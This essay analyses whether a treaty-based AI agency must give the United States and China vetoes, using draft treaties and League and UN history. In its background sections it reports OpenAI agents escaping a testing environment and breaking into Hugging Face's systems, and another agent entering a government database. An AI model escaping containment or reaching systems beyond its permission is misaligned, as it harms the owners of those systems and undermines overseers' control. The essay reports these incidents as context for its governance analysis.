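# Great-Power Vetoes as the Price of United States and Chinese Participation in an AI Agency

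## Background: what a veto is and why an AI agency raises the question

A veto is the power of one member of a body to stop a decision, whatever the others want. The best-known vetoes are in the United Nations Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security. The UN Charter of 1945 gave them to five states, which diplomats call the permanent five or P5: China, France, the Soviet Union (Russia now holds its seat), the United Kingdom and the United States.

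An international agency with power over advanced artificial intelligence would need the participation of the United States and China, the two leading developers of the technology. Each might refuse to join if other states could outvote it. A veto would address that worry, but it would also let either country block the agency when its founders most wanted it to act. The agency's designers therefore have to decide whether to offer vetoes and, if so, over which decisions.

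### How international bodies decide

Many international bodies give each member state one vote. Under simple majority rule, a proposal passes if more members vote for it than against it. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, often two-thirds. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, requires two-thirds for important questions such as the budget and a simple majority for the rest. The United States and Liechtenstein each have one vote there. Large states can accept losing votes in the Assembly partly because most of its resolutions are not binding.

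Some bodies instead weight votes, for example by how much money each member contributes. Weighting can give a member a veto even if the treaty doesn't explicitly grant one. If a decision needs a share *q* of all the votes, any member with a share larger than 1 − *q* can block it alone. With a two-thirds threshold, a member needs more than a third of the votes to do this. An AI agency that allotted votes by computing power might therefore give the United States, and perhaps China, a veto.

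A body that works by consensus takes a decision only if no member present formally objects. Silence counts as assent, but any member, however small, can veto a decision by objecting. Under negative consensus, a decision takes effect unless every member objects to it, so no single member can block it. The Security Council's system lies between majority rule and consensus, because it counts votes but lets only a few named states block a decision alone.

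### What a veto can and cannot do

A veto lets a member block a proposal, but the member still needs other members' votes to pass its own. If the United States and China both held vetoes in an AI agency, and the United States wanted the agency to inspect a Chinese data centre, China could block the inspection and the American veto would not help. A veto also does not stop the other members from acting together outside the organization.

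What a veto protects depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the body decides nothing. If developers may train any large AI model until the agency forbids it, a state with a veto can shield its own companies indefinitely by blocking the prohibition. If developers first need a licence from the agency, the state can instead use its veto to hold up a rival's companies by blocking their licences.

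The second design is under discussion. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, told the Security Council in September 2026 that frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) should be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). If an international agency issued such licences, and the United States and China each had a veto over them, either could block the other's most advanced work. It is hard to see both governments accepting that, so a licensing agency might need a very different voting rule from an agency that only issues prohibitions.

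### The Security Council's rule

Article 27 of the UN Charter sets out how the Security Council votes. The Council has five permanent members and ten others whom the General Assembly elects for two-year terms, and each member has one vote. Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda, need nine votes in favour from any members. All other decisions need nine votes that include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". The veto comes from that phrase, though the word "veto" does not appear in the Charter. The article also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on its peaceful settlement.

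The Council interprets "concurring votes" to mean that a permanent member blocks a decision only by voting against it, not by abstaining or staying away. Read literally, the phrase would require all five permanent members to vote yes. Under the Council's interpretation, a government can let through a resolution it dislikes without endorsing it.

The voting rules have some odd results. A resolution with fourteen votes for and one against fails only if the opponent is a permanent member. A resolution can pass with nine votes for and six against if all six opponents are elected members. It can also pass with nine votes for and all five permanent members abstaining, so the elected members could in principle carry a resolution that no permanent member supports. A resolution with eight votes for and seven abstentions fails, even though no member voted against it.

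The permanent five therefore cannot pass anything on their own, since they need four elected members to reach the required nine votes. Seven elected members can together block a resolution by declining to vote for it, while a permanent member can block one alone. Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and required seven votes, so the permanent five needed the votes of only two elected members. The amendment that enlarged the Council left the veto unchanged.

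Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The General Assembly has no comparable general power to bind states, and no state has a veto there. So the Charter gives the great powers the most protection in the organ with the most power over them. An AI agency that only published assessments could probably manage without vetoes, but one that could order a government to shut down a training run would have the kind of authority that came with vetoes in 1945.

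### What an AI agency might decide

Proposals for AI institutions differ widely in how much authority they involve. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 of them by function. Some functions, such as building scientific consensus or doing joint research, don't require anyone to obey the institution, but others do, especially enforcing standards or restrictions and responding to emergencies.

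The requests that experts and executives made to the Security Council in September 2026, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), suggest what work an agency might take on first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and for fast, accurate reporting of AI incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, suggested requiring companies to hand over full records of what their AI agents had done.

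An agency that did all this and also had enforcement powers would have to make at least the following decisions. The last column gives the likely default outcome if one state blocked that decision.

| Decision | What the agency would settle | If one state blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Which tests a model must pass, and how to measure its capabilities | The old standards stay, or there are none |
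| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident, who reports it and how fast | Governments and companies report what they choose |
| Inspections | Which laboratories and data centres inspectors visit, including challenge inspections, made at another state's request on suspicion of a breach | The site stays closed |
| Limits on training | How much computing power a developer may use, or which models need a licence | Training continues; under a licensing rule, it does not start |
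| Penalties | Whether a state or company broke the rules, and what follows | The breach has no consequences |
| Budget | How much the agency spends and who pays | Last year's budget carries over, or the money runs out |
| Head | Who runs the agency and directs its staff | The post stays empty, or a deputy fills it |

A great power would care about some of these decisions more than others. It could accept a test it thought badly designed much more easily than a limit on its companies' training, or foreign inspectors in a laboratory that also works for its armed forces. A veto over either the budget or the choice of a head may make other vetoes unnecessary, even though those decisions seem more routine, because a state could use it to leave the agency without money or a leader.

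### Why the United States and China

*AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (Reuters, 2026) called the United States and China the two leading powers in AI development. It also described an incident involving AI systems from both countries. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, an American company, escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools came with more restrictions.

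A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and inspectors cannot enter a data centre if the country's government keeps them out. An agency without the United States and China could therefore set limits on training for everyone except the developers most likely to exceed them. Having only one of the two countries would not be enough, because each treats AI as a race with the other, and a government that accepted limits while its rival did not would expect to fall behind.

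Other states can regulate AI without the United States or China. The European Union did so with its AI Act, which Natorski describes as the first international legally binding regulation of AI. The Act applies to foreign companies that want to sell in the European market, which gives the EU real leverage over products. It has much less leverage over a model that a company trains in California or Hangzhou and keeps for its own use.

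There is also an objection in principle to giving any country special status. When China launched a new AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua reported the speech in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres wanted every nation to have a seat at the table. A country can have a seat while others hold a veto, as the ten elected members of the Security Council do, but it then has much less influence.

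### Where matters stand in December 2026

No international agency has the power to inspect, license or limit the development of advanced AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai, is the closest in form. *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, among them Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Neither AsiaOne nor Xinhua names the United States among the founders. By 10 November, there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026). WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational, and China said it would focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in poorer countries.

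The clearest recent test of opinion among the great powers came in the Security Council on 23 September 2026, when France, which held the rotating presidency, convened a meeting on AI and international security. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists earlier formal meetings on AI, which Britain called in July 2023 and the United States called in December 2024. The 2026 meeting was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It followed the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, and on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government database.

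The United States and China took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for the early creation of a broadly agreed global framework, as Xinhua reported in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

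The other three permanent members split as well. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN, while Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be…* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to pursue a single set of global standards when Britain takes over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Three of the five therefore spoke for common rules of some kind. Under Article 27, the Council still could not create a binding regime itself if either the United States or Russia voted against the resolution.

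The clash left the question of vetoes open, because Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether global governance of AI should exist, not about how a governing body should vote. In Xinhua's account, Fu did not explain how the framework would make decisions or whether China would accept being outvoted. A government can want an agency and still insist on a veto, and one that rejects every agency now might join later if it were guaranteed the power to block what it feared. The two countries can also agree on small matters, and the Center on International Cooperation notes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents.

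There are three plausible answers to whether an AI agency must give the United States and China vetoes. The first is that full vetoes are unavoidable, because neither state will accept binding decisions it cannot block, and an agency without vetoes would govern little that matters. If so, great powers should have joined earlier organisations when they got a veto and stayed out when they did not. The second is that vetoes can be confined to some decisions. The two states might insist on a veto over limits on their own AI training but let a majority choose the tests or the agency's head. This depends on whether anyone can define which decisions are subject to veto and keep to that definition when both states have strong reasons to widen it. The third is that vetoes would defeat the agency's purpose, because the states most in need of restraint could refuse it. The first and third answers could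 both be true, in which case no agency that included both states could do its job.

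## The voting rules in draft agreements for an AI agency

The most detailed draft agreement for an AI agency gives the United States and China a veto over almost everything the agency would do. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains fifteen articles of treaty text with commentary on each. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods.

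Scher and colleagues' agreement would therefore ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They accept that the political will for this does not yet exist, and offer the text as an example of what governments might negotiate.

### Two members, each with a veto

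Article III creates an Executive Council and, under it, a Coalition Technical Body whose staff would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Technical Body's head and approves challenge inspections. All its "proactive" decisions need consensus. The draft doesn't define "proactive", but MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as governing by "unanimous consensus". Each Council member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

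The head serves for four years and can serve a second term. Both governments must agree on the appointment, so either could leave the post empty. Either could also keep in office a head whom the other wanted to dismiss. The Council's members pay for the regular budget on a scale they set themselves. Article III has no fallback for a year when the members cannot agree on a budget or a head.

Scher and colleagues defend these voting rules mainly as a reflection of power, since an agreement that cannot work without the United States and China has to accommodate their strategic interests. A small council can also change the agreement's rules quickly, because few governments have to agree. Requiring both countries' consent makes those rules hard to weaken. If American companies persuaded Washington to seek a higher training limit, Beijing could refuse.

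But either government could also refuse to lower the limit, and a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. They want to ban the research behind this trend. If the ban failed and the trend continued for two years, a training run at the old limit would produce a capability that had once required nine times as much computation.

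If waiting would pose a security risk, the draft lets the head immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that owners may keep unmonitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so either member can end it by withholding consent. It is unclear whether a member could veto the change sooner. The general veto over the Technical Body has no exception for emergencies, but if it applied from the first day, the change would not be guaranteed to last thirty days. The draft also leaves unclear whether the head could reissue the same change on day thirty-one, though a head who did this repeatedly to get around a veto would risk being denied a second term.

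There is no separate rule for adding members to the Council. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which takes effect when the Council agrees by consensus, so the United States and China would each have to accept a newcomer. Other parties can recommend amendments, and the Council may invite some of those parties to its debates, but they have no vote. Each new member would also have a veto unless the amendment changed the voting rule. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of members to negotiation, and MIRI's *Summary* says the Council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of the original two.

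One provision comes close to the licensing system that seemed so hard for both governments to accept. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and either can refuse. This mutual veto makes more sense in an agreement meant to halt AI progress than in one meant to manage it, because training does not start if the inspectors disagree.

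### A suspected data centre in China

Suppose American satellites detect unusual heat and power use at a site in western China, and analysts in Washington conclude that it is a hidden data centre with several thousand AI chips. Article V requires each country to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the analysts are right, China has broken the agreement, whether or not anyone is training a model there.

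The United States could start with the dispute procedure in Article XI by sending its concern to China, the agency's head and the Council. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the site. If the explanation didn't satisfy the United States, it could ask the Council for a challenge inspection. It could also go straight to the Council under Article X, which lets any party request an inspection and requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities.

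China can block the request at this point because Article X requires the Council's consensus and China is one of the Council's two members. The draft does not require a member to abstain when the site is on its own territory, whereas the UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes. China might not have to refuse openly, because the Council has no deadline for its decision and may ask for more information first. The deadlines of 36 hours and five days apply to the accused government's reply.

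If China agreed, perhaps because the site held nothing prohibited, it would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. China would still have a say in who came, because the requesting country and the inspected country must both approve the team. The Technical Body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors ready, which should limit haggling. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, though the Council can change this cap by consensus.

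Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections in MIRI's draft on the challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but left out the Convention's voting rule, which has the opposite default. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the executive council vote to stop it, so the accused state can't block it alone or with the help of a few friendly states.

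China could also block the steps that would normally follow an inspection. Under Article XI, the Council determines whether a party has violated the agreement. It must find a violation before it can order extra monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. If that finding requires consensus, as MIRI's *Summary* suggests, China could prevent the agency from finding that the site violates the agreement, however good the evidence.

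The United States might still learn a good deal through its own investigations, without entering the building. Article X provides for separate American and Chinese verification efforts, and the Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both, unfiltered. The agreement would forbid China to interfere with American satellites or hide activities from them, and other parties would have to offer asylum to a Chinese engineer who reported the site.

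The United States could also withhold its consent on other matters. American inspectors could refuse to approve China's medium-sized training runs, and Washington could block China's imports of chip-making equipment, since each transfer needs the Council's consensus. The draft doesn't present these powers as penalties, but they would give the United States something to trade for an inspection, and China could respond in the same way.

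Finally, Article XII lets a party take what the draft calls protective actions without the Council's prior approval. Outside emergencies, a government should first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China also has a veto. After that, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It must publicly explain its actions and stop when the threat has ended, and other parties promise not to retaliate.

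The legal test for such action is harder to meet than it looks. The United States would need credible evidence that China was pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or was about to. The draft presumes this aim when unauthorised AI development exceeds the training limits. But satellite images don't show whether the chips in a data centre are training a new model or running an old one. An inspection could settle that, but China has just blocked it, and the draft does not treat the refusal itself as evidence.

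If the United States acted anyway, the Council would review afterwards whether the action was necessary and proportionate. The United States could presumably veto a finding against itself. The consensus rule would therefore protect China from a finding about the data centre and the United States from a finding about the attack on it.

China's veto thus restrains the agency but not the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires, and they hope that quick procedures will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. Against China, though, military action is a poor substitute for an inspection. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, which might retaliate even if it had promised in a treaty not to. Sanctions and a refusal to cooperate are more realistic responses.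 The United States can already use both, but the agreement would give it better information. The agreement would be more effective against a country outside the Council, which could not veto an inspection that the United States and China both wanted.

### Majority rule and weighted votes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives no state a veto. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and shares much of its wording with the MIRI agreement. The treaty's executive council would have 15 members, each with one vote: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten states that the parties elect for two-year terms. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, and two-thirds can appoint or dismiss the head. If the head makes an emergency change, the council has 24 hours to reach consensus on keeping it past thirty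 days, after which it decides by majority.

Under this rule, China could not keep inspectors out of the suspected data centre by itself. If all 15 members voted, the United States would need seven others on its side. Eight countries could also send inspectors to an American laboratory over the United States' objection. The five permanent members would keep their permanent seats but lose the veto they have in the UN Security Council. The great powers would probably strike out this part of the treaty first. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed it, admit that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law.

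Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a veto to the United States but not to China. The proposed joint project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, so its voting rule would also govern much of the world's AI development. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, which governments founded to own a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because the uses of AGI will be mainly commercial.

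Each country's votes would be proportional to its share of the investment. The United States would hold 52%, and eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15%. Countries that comply with the project's rules would share 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or how to enforce the rules, would need two-thirds, so the United States could also block them. China could join as a later member, but even if it bought the whole 23%, it would have less than the third of the votes needed to block a major decision alone.

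The others' power to restrain the United States is less clear. If all the shares carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, just enough for a major decision. But shares bought by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the entire 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty in its appendix omits that condition.

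MacAskill gives the United States so much voting power because he thinks it would otherwise build AGI without partners. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes Washington would not accept it, and he prefers a coalition of democracies in any case. He also thinks this project would be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council than one under the UN, which he counts as an advantage. He recognises that China is less likely to take part under this design, which could lead to a race or a conflict.

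In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also favours a project that the United States would lead with its allies. He calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is very high. Excluding China avoids a Chinese veto over the project, but leaves China free to build its own.

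Some of these proposals would also build vetoes into the hardware. Belfield describes chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically, which he compares to distributing a veto. Under MacAskill's plan, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over. A founding country with few votes could use such a switch to stop a project that it could not block by voting. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips, but they leave them out of their draft.

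### Proposals that leave voting open

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is named after the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control and abolish the veto over punishments for violations. The coalition's president, Rufo Guerreschi, wants Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to lead an AI treaty together. He argues that no treaty will matter unless both countries sign it, and that neither leader would accept one that somebody else led. His published appeal for support proposes no voting rule and takes no position on vetoes, though leaders unwilling to accept a treaty led by somebody else would presumably want them.

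In May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member rather than a joint leader. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports his argument that the United States could use its lead in AI to create a system of governance that made the technology safer. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) says that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, but it gives no voting rule.

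OpenAI repeated the idea that summer, but the reported versions left open how the body would vote. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman proposed a forum under American leadership that would set standards and give countries and companies that followed them access to the technology. He also argued that no single country should dominate AI. In September, the company asked the United States to lead on standards for frontier and self-improving AI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026).

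A body "led by the United States" could have very different voting rules. If the United States chaired a forum that worked by consensus, China and every other member would have a veto. If leadership meant a majority of the votes, as in MacAskill's project, the United States could overrule China whenever it wished. China would have most reason to refuse to join if the body could also cut off its access to advanced models.

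## Whether vetoes brought the great powers in: 1919, 1945 and 1946

The drafts that give the United States and China vetoes assume that great powers will join a strong international body only if they can block its decisions. This assumption draws on familiar history. The United States never joined the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up to prevent another, and the League failed. The drafters of the UN Charter then gave five great powers a veto, and all five joined and have stayed.

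Many lawyers consider it settled that the great powers would not have joined the United Nations without vetoes. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) questions this view and quotes the jurist Richard Goldstone as an example of it. Goldstone sees "no question" that China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would have stayed out without permanent seats and vetoes. Harry Truman, the American president when the UN Charter was signed, later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto.

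The trouble with this history is that the League offered the United States a veto too.

### The veto the United States turned down

Under Article 5 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, most decisions of the League's Council and Assembly needed the agreement of every member present. A majority could decide only procedural matters. The Covenant, reproduced with notes in the State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, also reserved a permanent Council seat for the United States, which would therefore have been able to block most Council decisions.

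The main exception was Article 15. When the Council reported on a dispute between members, the votes of the parties did not count towards unanimity. If the United States had had a dispute with Japan, the other members could have agreed on a report against it. Even then, they would only have promised not to go to war with whichever side followed the report's recommendations. If they failed to agree, each could act as it thought right.

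On 19 August 1919, President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the White House that, unless the United States was itself a party to the dispute, the Council could not even give advice without "her own affirmative vote" (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Treaty of Peace with Germany*, 1919). He also told them that each government was free to reject the advice. The senators who voted the treaty down three months later can't have overlooked the veto.

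Their main objection was to Article 10, which committed members to preserve one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. Wilson called this a moral obligation and not a legal one, which did little to reassure Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican Senate leader and committee chairman. Lodge (1919), in *The Senate and the League of Nations*, attached fourteen conditions, known as reservations, to American membership. Under the second, the United States would have no duty to defend any other country, or to use its forces under the treaty, unless Congress decided to in that particular case.

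A veto in the Council could not have met this objection. The promise in Article 10 came from the treaty itself, so it would still have bound the United States even if an American delegate had blocked the Council's advice. The delegate would also have spoken for the president, while the senators wanted to protect the powers of Congress.

William Borah, a senator who opposed the League on any terms, said of the veto, "However you view the question of unanimous consent, it does not protect us." He pointed to the recent peace conference, where Japan had threatened not to sign unless it received Shandong, a German-held territory in China, and Wilson had given in despite disliking the deal. Borah expected other powers to threaten to leave the League in the same way, and the single American on the Council to go along. He thought Congress would then have a technical right to refuse troops but would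 not dare to use it.

Some senators wanted Congress to control how the American delegate voted on the Council. One proposed reservation would have forbidden the delegate to consent to any plan that might involve American forces until Congress had authorised it. It failed by 34 votes to 50, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 115*. Lodge's own reservation on Article 10 had more support. In March 1920 senators voted 54 to 26 for a broader version that also ruled out economic pressure on another country's behalf, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*.

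Another of Lodge's reservations would have protected the United States from other countries' vetoes. Under Article 8 of the Covenant, a government that had adopted a limit on its armaments could not exceed it without the Council's agreement, so any Council member could have held the United States to an old limit. Lodge's reservation would have let the United States rearm without that agreement in a war or under threat of invasion. The MIRI draft would bind the United States and China to its training limit in the same way that Article 8 bound governments to their arms limits.

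The Senate did have some concerns about voting power. Britain, its dominions and India had six votes in the Assembly, and an amendment to give the United States as many failed by 38 to 40 in October 1919 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). Lodge's fourteenth reservation addressed disputes involving the United States, in which it would lose its veto. In a dispute with Britain, the United States would not accept any finding on which Britain or Canada had voted. The Senate's objections therefore included this gap in the veto, but Article 10 mattered more.

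### Why the treaty failed

The Senate voted on the treaty twice on 19 November 1919, and ratification needed a two-thirds majority. The treaty failed by 39 to 55 with Lodge's reservations and by 38 to 53 without them, according to the United States Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*. The 39 and the 38 were mostly different senators, so well over two-thirds of the Senate voted that day to join the League on one set of terms or the other.

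Wilson had told his supporters to vote against Lodge's version, which he said would nullify the treaty. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*, he held to this even after Britain and France indicated that they would accept the reservations. In March 1920 about half the Democrats who had followed him voted for the treaty with reservations, but its 49 to 35 majority was seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks a compromise would probably have passed. Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight* goes further and puts much of the blame on Wilson, since most of the senators who wanted reservations were willing to join the League.

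The American refusal to join the League of Nations is poor evidence that a great power needs a veto to join. The United States was offered one. It stayed out because of a dispute over Article 10 and its president's stubbornness.

The League's other great powers had the same veto, and they did join: Britain, France, Italy and Japan at the start, Germany in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934. Four of the six later left or were expelled. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan over its occupation of Manchuria. Only Japan voted no, and its vote did not count because it was a party to the dispute. It gave notice of withdrawal a month later. Italy left after the other members had found that its invasion of Ethiopia broke the Covenant and had imposed sanctions. Germany left over disarmament without having lost such a vote, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for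 attacking Finland.

Japan and Italy leaving the League supports the case for vetoes better than the American refusal to join does. Both left after other countries had judged them without their consent. But a veto would have kept them in only by stopping the League from objecting to the conquests of Manchuria and Ethiopia, the kind of aggression it existed to prevent.

### How the great powers agreed on a veto

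American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials began drafting the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in talks from August to October 1944. The Soviet delegation wanted a veto over everything, including whether the Security Council could discuss a dispute, while the British thought that a party to a dispute should not vote on it.

The American position lay between them. James Byrnes, who attended the later talks and became secretary of state in July 1945, recalled in *Byrnes Describes Early Differences* that the United States insisted on its own consent before the Council committed American forces, but did not think the veto should cover every matter. President Franklin Roosevelt sent Stalin a compromise on 5 December 1944, and Roosevelt, Stalin and Churchill settled the matter at Yalta in February 1945.

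The Yalta formula became the voting rule in Article 27 of the Charter. A permanent member that was a party to a dispute had to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but it could veto sanctions or force against itself.

The four governments did not present this as a new privilege. The State Department's minutes of an American delegation meeting show the four revising a joint statement on the formula, partly in words that China had proposed. In the statement, they pointed out that permanent members of the League's Council had always had a veto. The Charter would take the veto away from ordinary members and let the great powers block penalties against themselves, which the League's rules had not allowed.

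### The fight at San Francisco

Fifty states negotiated the final text at San Francisco between April and June 1945. The smaller ones, led by Australia, mostly attacked the veto's scope. Australia's Department of External Affairs (1945) told its diplomats that the country's amendments would confine the veto to enforcement and remove it from the peaceful settlement of disputes. Herbert Evatt, the external affairs minister, argued that the Yalta formula would absurdly let a great power with no part in a dispute stop the Council from helping to settle it, even if both parties and the ten other Council members wanted the help.

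Most of the countries that spoke agreed with him. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945) listed fourteen that gave strong support in committee in May, including Canada, Belgium, Brazil and Egypt. The nine opponents were the four sponsoring powers, Czechoslovakia, Norway, Yugoslavia and two Soviet republics with their own seats. South Africa said it would vote for the formula only to keep the great powers united, and France accepted it for the same reason.

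The amendment needed a two-thirds majority, but in June it lost by 10 votes to 20, with 15 abstentions and five countries absent. In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), Evatt had predicted a poor result because "under great pressure most countries will yield". A second cable, also titled *Evatt to Chifley* (1945) and sent minutes after the count, lists Belgium and Canada among the abstainers.

Senator Tom Connally openly pressed the delegates to accept the veto. Francis Wilcox, an adviser to the American delegation, described how Connally tore up a copy of the Charter in front of them and told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but people would ask them where the Charter was.

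A warning like that is weak evidence of what the great powers would have done, because any government that wants a veto has a reason to say it will walk out without one. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Bruce*, wrote in July that a "firm front" would have brought the Soviet Union most of the way to the Australian position, which was a veto over military and economic sanctions only. He blamed the British for giving in. He also pointed out that Moscow had backed down over the General Assembly's right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. Stalin had made a similar concession in early June, when Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins persuaded him to drop the demand for a veto over what the Security Council could discuss.

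Evatt was probably too confident, because he was explaining away a defeat and because a government gives up less by letting other countries talk than by letting them make recommendations about its allies. But his amendment would still have left the great powers a veto over sanctions and force, so its defeat doesn't show whether they would have joined without any veto.

### Why the Senate said yes

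The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. Truman's belief that the veto made this possible has some merit. The League's Council could only advise on the use of force, while the Security Council could give orders, so a senator might well have insisted on a veto in the Security Council even if he had seen little use for one in the League.

But much else had changed since 1920. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that after Pearl Harbor, many Americans concluded that Wilson had been right about the League. According to Origins, Roosevelt's administration encouraged them by portraying sceptics of the new organisation as isolationists who had helped cause the war. Just before the Charter was signed, Time reported that "almost no one of consequence" in the United States still opposed it, and that nearly everyone seemed to think any charter was better than none. If that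 was accurate, the Senate might have accepted a narrower veto.

The old argument about troops also continued. The Spectator (1945) reported in July that Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, had raised the question of Congress's consent during the committee's hearings. The magazine worried more about reservations that would weaken the Charter than about rejection. Arthur Vandenberg, another Republican, stressed that the United States could still withdraw.

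The Congressional Record (1945) shows that on the day of the vote, the Senate received a statement from Truman promising to ask Congress to approve any agreement by the United States to supply forces to the Security Council. This was close to what Lodge had demanded and Wilson had refused. Because the Senate of 1945 got both a veto and a say over troops, the vote can't show which of them it needed.

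### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The closest precedent for an AI agency came a year later, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 the UN created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council and Canada. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to a weapon, from uranium mines onwards, and would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. A state that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member could veto.

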